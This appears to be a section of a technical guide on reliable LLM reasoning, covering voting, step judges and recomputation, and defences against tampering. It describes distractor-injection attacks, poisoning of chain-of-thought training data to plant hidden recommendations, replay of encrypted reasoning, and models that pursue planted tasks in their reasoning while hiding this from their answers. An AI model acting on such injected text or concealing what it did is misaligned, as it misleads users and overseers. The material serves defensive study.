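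Voting across different models helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models judged how the events behind prediction markets had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have reached 91% if their errors had been independent. But the measured correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69. At a correlation of 0.6, the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated errors, predicts that a majority vote would be right only about 83% of the time. The two open models, DeepSeek and Llama, had the most similar errors.

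The effect of correlation can also be expressed as the number of independent voters the group is equivalent to. For three voters with correlation ρ, the usual formula is 3/(1 + 2ρ), which gives 1.4 at ρ = 0.6. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses this kind of measure to study debates among three agents. Discussion made the agents more likely to be right or wrong together, and its most consistent effect was to increase their agreement on errors. A system should therefore collect votes before the agents see each other's answers.

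### Checks by ordinary software

Both wrong answers at MAKER's hardest step were illegal moves, so a few lines of code could have rejected them without any vote. A check like this takes little compute and can catch errors that the model tends to miss.

Software can check some tasks more fully than others. *DIANOIA* (2026) distinguishes tasks with complete checks, such as programming problems with tests, from mathematics questions, where a check gives only partial information, and from open-ended tasks with no outside check. Even in the first group, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

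In the buttons problem, checking the arithmetic with a calculator would catch the error in 42 + 14 = 54, but it would miss a wrong starting number if the sum itself was correct. To catch that, the check has to start from the figures in the question.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest option. They accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a long proof is as trustworthy as a short one. But a person or model must first translate the problem and the reasoning into the checker's language. If the translated theorem differs from the original question, a valid proof of the theorem doesn't answer that question.

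### Models that judge steps

Developers can use another model to check a step when no program can. Some train a process reward model to score each step, while others prompt a general model to judge it.

Scores on older benchmarks overstate how well step checking works on hard problems. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. The errors in these solutions occurred naturally. As a judge, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps and scored 70.6% on finding the first error in a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 on finding first errors in an earlier benchmark but only 37.3 in *Hard2Verify*. The weaker judges failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

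Stronger models still accept invalid proofs and reject valid ones. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs, almost always because it was too strict, and accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

A judge does better when it has to consider only one step. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 correct mathematics solutions, typically 13 steps long, and replaced one step in the middle of each with a plausible but illogical one. When OpenAI's o4-mini was given a single step to judge, along with the steps before it, it caught 92.0% of the bad steps and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the good ones. When given the whole chain, it identified the replaced step 68.0% of the time and flagged an error in 40.4% of the correct chains. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1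 flagged about half of the correct chains.

How the system uses the flags matters as much as the error rates. If it rejected a chain whenever any step was flagged, a 10.4% false alarm rate on each of 13 steps would reject about 76% of correct chains, assuming the false alarms are independent. If it instead checks each step as the model writes it and retries only the flagged ones, each false alarm adds just one more attempt.

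With o4-mini's rates, this would cut a per-step error rate of 1% to about 0.09%, and a 100-step chain would be correct 91% of the time. Each step would need about 2.3 calls, including the checks. A majority vote of three independent calls per step would lower the error rate further, to 0.03%, but this advantage would disappear if all the voters shared even one error in ten. The estimate for checking is also optimistic, because it assumes that the judge catches natural errors as often as injected ones.

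### Whether the judge reads the steps

A judge can give good verdicts on most solutions by looking only at the answer. To find out whether judges do this, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* audited a published score that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. The researchers took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered versions of each. Three models then judged every version three times, with the majority verdict deciding. These are the percentages they accepted:

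| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One wrong number in the middle, right answer | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, right answer | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Wrong final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout the chain | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of the chain made no measurable difference to any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the rest of the chain contained the same wrong value. They were therefore responding largely to whether the chain and the answer agreed. R1-distill, the judge the score was designed to use, accepted most wrong answers either way.

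The result for the number in the middle is limited because the researchers picked the number at random, in chains that mostly ran to thousands of tokens, and did not check whether later steps used it. Some of the edits may have been harmless slips in a side calculation. This could also explain part of the contrast with Mittal and Arike, whose judges saw much shorter solutions and whose edits always broke the logic of a step.

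Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found the same bias with other kinds of flaw. They removed a premise or a step from correct solutions, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with a circular one, always keeping the right answer. Nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%. The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked that the answers matched. In open models, replacing the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one often reversed the verdict, which is good evidence that the answer influenced the judgment.

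Missing steps were the hardest flaw for every model to detect, and people did little better than chance on them too. This may be less serious because a reader can often fill in a missing step. Invented facts are more worrying. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a judge with 26 billion parameters flagged only 29.3% of solutions containing a made-up supporting fact.

Giving the judge the correct answer helps it detect errors more than it helps it locate them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), providing the answer reduced the share of faulty chains that judges missed from 38% to 17%. The share in which they named the exact step rose from about 26% to 38%, and the share in which they flagged a step after the first error rose from 21% to 35%.

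Anyone who plans to rely on a judge can run the same kind of audit. It requires a few hundred correct solutions, which measure false alarms, and a copy of each with an error inserted in the reasoning but the final answer unchanged. Later steps should depend on the inserted error. If the judge approves both versions equally often, its approval is not evidence that the reasoning is correct.

### When to vote, check or recompute

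Recomputing means deriving a value again from a source the error hasn't reached, such as the question or the original records. It is the only one of the three methods that can repair a corrupted state, but the model is often a poor choice for doing it. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the running total at every turn by adding up the whole history again. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then failed sooner because the extra text filled their context. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new mistakes while recalculating. A program that adds up the original numbers avoids both problems.

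When a judge flags a step and the model has to redo the work, the model should restart from somewhat before the flagged step. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models placed the error too late in 25–30% of cases, which left the real error in the text they continued from. Corrections succeeded 7.7% more often when the retained text was free of errors.

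| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software can test the result of a step | Check every step and retry the failures | The test covers too little |
| A short problem with an exact final answer | Vote on whole answers | The most common answer is wrong |
| Many small steps with exact results and no test | Vote on each step | Voters share an error |
| Steps in prose that can't be matched | Have an audited judge check one step at a time | The judge misses errors or follows the answer |
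| A value carried through many steps | Recompute it with a program from the original data | The original data is wrong |
| An error somewhere earlier in the chain | Restart from before the flagged step | The restart still contains the error |
| A step that fails in the same way each time | Use a tool or a more capable model | The new method shares the weakness |

A small trial can show whether voting is worth paying for. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 typical steps twice and finds 20 errors in each run. If the errors were independent, the two runs would usually share none. If they share 10, about half of the errors recur on a second attempt, and voting will not fix most of those. The money is then better spent on a check that works differently from the model.

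## Protecting reasoning against deliberate tampering

Voting and retrying work best when copies of a model make different mistakes, but an attacker can cause the same mistake in all of them. Suppose three copies look up a ticket that costs $560. If a random fault makes one copy misread the price, the other two outvote it. But all three will agree on $540 if an attacker changes the price on the web page to that amount. Adding copies doesn't help, because the rules for outvoting malicious copies assume that most copies are good.

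### What an attacker can choose

An attacker can place an error where it does the most damage. In the four-step solutions that Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested, a wrong number did the most harm in the last step, so an attacker would alter that step. Attackers can rarely edit a chain of thought directly, but one who controls the last tool result before the answer might have a similar effect.

The attacker can also make the error plausible and repeat it. Both tactics have worked on DeepSeek-R1. It adopted results with a single changed digit, and it agreed to help with insurance fraud after two edits to its reasoning but not after one.

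False text can reach a model through a tool's output, a retrieved document or another agent's message. It can also be saved in an agent's memory, where the agent may reread it in many later tasks. Attackers can also alter training examples, which is slower but changes the model itself, so its context later contains no false text to detect.

### Planted tasks

In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only add text to the user's message. The attacker planted an unrelated task, such as a competition problem, a logic puzzle or a simple sum, and an instruction that conflicted with the real task. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the six models, first without a planted task and then as a range over five kinds of planted task. In the judging test, the model had to choose the better of two answers.

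| Model | Knowledge questions | Mathematics | Tool use | Judging answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 → 85–90 | 98 → 69–96 | 55 → 53–54 | 85 → 80–83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 → under 1 | 96 → under 4 | 50 → 9–44 | 71 → under 2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63 → 17–59 | 87 → 57–78 | 33 → 20–27 | 54 → 2–21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → under 13 | 94 → 9–32 | 56 → 36–49 | 71 → under 3 |

R1 scored well below the roughly 25% it would have got on the knowledge questions by guessing, so it must usually have been responding to something other than the question. Simple sums often did as much harm as competition problems. Plain injected commands, with no task to solve, also reduced R1 to under 1% on the knowledge questions and Qwen3-8B to about 2%. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from obeying the planted instruction, and less from the extra reasoning the paper emphasises. In tool use,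 however, the planted tasks hurt the three open models more than plain commands did.

Some models worked on the planted task in their reasoning but did not mention it in the answer. A model used to label the distracted responses put 75% of R1's and 30% of Claude's in this category. Someone reading only the answers in these cases would have seen no sign of the attack.

As a defence, the researchers fine-tuned four small open models on about 5,100 good responses to prompts with planted tasks, then on 1,500 pairs of better and worse responses. Under attack, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from about 4% to 58% on knowledge questions and from 28% to 76% on mathematics. Both scores were still well below those it achieved without an attack. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained only 9 points on knowledge questions and became slightly worse at judging.

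The training data and the test used the same kinds of planted tasks, so the results show that a model can learn to ignore a familiar attack, but they don't show how it would handle a new one.

### Altered reasoning in training data

Many developers fine-tune models on chains of thought downloaded from public sites. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered 1% of the chains in such collections, in most experiments 10 out of 1,000, and left every question and final answer unchanged. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the altered data, then asked it 100 questions of a kind absent from that data.

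| Attacker's goal | Subject of the altered chains | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a made-up chemistry textbook | Chemistry | 79% |
| Recommend a particular VPN (a privacy service) | Chemistry | 69% |
| Repeat a false claim about chemistry | Chemistry | 43% |
| Overstate the privacy that a VPN gives | Chemistry | 22% |
| Use a wrong software library when collecting data from websites | Various programming tasks | 98% |

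Before fine-tuning, the model did none of the first four things. Afterwards, it also scored 10 to 15 points higher on mathematics and science benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those would have seen an improvement. These scores changed little with the share of altered chains, which suggests the gain came from the rest of the data.

Longer thinking did not remove the effect. The textbook recommendation appeared about 80% of the time however long the model thought. The false chemistry claim became somewhat less common as the limit on thinking rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but more common again at 4,096 and above.

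Filtering the data worked poorly too. One filter, which removed chains that looked unusual to a language model, caught 15% of the altered chains but also discarded 18% of the clean ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated each chain for consistency, caught 18% of the better-hidden alterations at a setting that discarded 14% of the clean chains. Checking final answers would catch none of the altered chains, because their answers were all correct.

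Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack's success only from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model, preference training on mathematics lowered it from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a mathematics benchmark also fell from 64% to 51%. Developers therefore have good reason to care who produced their training data, even when the data passes every automatic check.

### What a security test has to add

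A model that recovers from random errors may still be easy to attack. R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered about 94% of the time in one of von Recum and colleagues' tests, but planted tasks lowered its mathematics scores by 9 to 31 points. The two tests differ in many ways (for example, the planted tasks came with instructions), but an attacker can use whichever method works.

Ordinary injection tests average over a fixed set of errors, but a security test should let the attacker study the defence and change tactics. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites work in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on security benchmarks.

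An attacker who can try many times may succeed even if the model withstood all 300 attempts in a test. The 95% Wilson interval for the attack's success rate would still extend to about 1.3%, and at that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once 72% of the time. The interval applies only to attacks like those in the test.

The test should measure whether the attacker achieved their goal, because accuracy can stay high or even rise when an attack succeeds, as it did with the poisoned training data. It should examine the model's answers, its actions and, where possible, its reasoning. It should also include tasks without an attack, because a model could stay secure by rejecting every document, which would make it useless.

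### Keeping untrusted text out of the reasoning

The most direct protection is to stop outsiders from writing in the model's turn. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that both models reject prefilling, like other recent Claude models. In July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and every Gemini model they tested still accepted prefilling of the visible reply. A ban also affects developers who used prefilling to control the format of an answer and researchers who need it for injection tests.

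A ban on prefilling does not cover documents and tool results. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises developers to use only tool results to send files that users would not expect Claude to trust, so that the model can treat them as outside information. But a model may not respect the tool-result label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models recognise their own reasoning more by its style than by the tags around it. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues reported in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (November 2026) that text imitating a model's own reasoning style can mislead agents that ignore the same request in ordinary wording.

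Removing reasoning tags from incoming text is not enough to prevent tampering. In a test of whether models would reveal protected data, attacks on GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded 13.4% of the time with the tags and 3.8% without them. Attacks on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next succeeded 10.6% of the time with the tags and 11.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Illendula and colleagues suggest training a filter to detect text that sounds like the model's own reasoning, but they did not test one. Such a filter might also block harmless documents, such as worked solutions to math problems.

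A stricter design would use ordinary software to extract only the value the model needs. If the software passes on only the ticket price from the page, any instructions planted there never reach the model. The price could still be false, and the method does not suit tasks that require reading the whole page.

### Recording where text came from

A system can label each value with its source and carry that label over to anything calculated from the value. If the $540 came from a web page, the total for the trip is also labeled as depending on that page. If someone later finds that the page was false, the labels show which results to discard. Such labels would have helped with the invented subscription charges that one of Hu and colleagues' agents copied into both a memo and a draft post.

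Tracing which inputs a value depends on is easy when a program handles the value, but tracing this for a model's reasoning is hard because any sentence may depend on anything the model has read. Asking the model what influenced it is unreliable, since models have usually failed to acknowledge inserted text that changed their answers.

Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to remove every later block of reasoning too, because the text may have affected any of it. If the text arrived at turn 40 of a 200-turn run, the reasoning from the last 160 turns is lost. This rule protects the reasoning but does not cover files the agent has changed in the meantime. The evidence for source records is indirect, and it is uncertain how many attacks they would prevent.

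### Authenticating stored reasoning

Several providers return a model's hidden reasoning to the developer in encrypted form, and the developer sends it back with the next request. OpenAI offers this for conversations that it does not store. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, Claude's encrypted reasoning also lets the service verify that Claude produced it. Such a check typically uses an authentication code, a short value calculated from the text with a secret key. If anyone changes the text, the code no longer matches. Software is much better suited to detecting edits than the model, which rarely notices changes to its reasoning.

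In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested this check at OpenAI and Anthropic for Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Both services rejected altered blocks of reasoning but accepted unaltered blocks copied into other conversations, and even into other accounts. The check confirmed that the provider's model had written a block, but not that the block belonged in that conversation.

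Panfilov and colleagues found the same weakness at Google and showed that many blocks also worked across models from the same provider. An attacker could therefore place genuine reasoning in a conversation where it did not belong, and the user could not read it because it was encrypted. The providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem, and by August the attacks no longer worked.

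The remedy is to include the context in the check. On Claude models with this protection, a block of reasoning is valid only after the same system prompt, tool definitions and earlier messages. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* describes how the company introduced it:

| Models | Accounts subject to the context check |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after August 31, 2026 |

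Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also ignore reasoning from unrelated accounts. Anthropic says this is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission, but it also catches many kinds of tampering. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a similar check that covers the session, the turn number and the history.

These checks make some legitimate changes harder. A developer who summarises old messages or changes the available tools may get an error. The service can instead drop the affected reasoning, but the model may then write considerably more to redo it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the reasoning on their own servers and give developers only a random identifier, but this requires more storage and complicates the service.

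Authentication can't detect reasoning that was wrong from the start. If Claude reads the false $540 in a tool result and relies on it, nobody has altered the conversation or the reasoning, so both pass the check.

### Recomputing key values from trusted inputs

To catch the false price, the system has to get the price again from a source the attacker can't reach, such as the airline's booking system. An ordinary program should compare the two prices, because a planted instruction could make a model ignore a difference. In Serval's experiment, restating the true count before every message eliminated counter errors. That experiment had no attacker, so it supports the method only if the source of the true value is secure.

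Each protected value needs a second source and some code, and someone has to decide in advance which values matter. The method fails if both sources copy from the same false page. It also offers little protection when there is no correct value to look up, such as when recommending a textbook.

Having the same model recompute the answer would not remove a bias learned from poisoned training data. If that model also wrote the checking program, it could introduce the same bias there. The model that used the wrong software library did so in 98% of its answers. People should therefore write or review the checking program.

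### Independent checks before consequential actions

Before an agent sends money or deletes a file, a person or a separate system can check the action, which limits the harm even if every earlier defence has failed. The check should examine the action itself, because a model that has followed a planted task may not mention the task in its answer. Illendula and colleagues recommend watching for actions that do not fit the task, such as a network connection while an agent is summarising a document, but they did not measure how well this works.

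False alarms can add a lot of work to such checks. When o4-mini judged individual steps in mathematics, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the good ones. At that rate, 1,000 harmless actions would produce about 104 unnecessary reviews, although the rate for actions could be quite different.

The same attack can also work on the checker. In their judging test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the planted task inside one of the answers being compared, and R1's accuracy fell from 71% to under 2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by at most about 5 points, so the choice of checker matters a lot.

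It is safer to show the checker only the proposed action and trusted records, without the web page or the agent's explanation. The checker could then confirm that the ticket payment goes to an approved airline and matches the price in the booking system, but it would have too little information to judge whether the traveller needed that flight.
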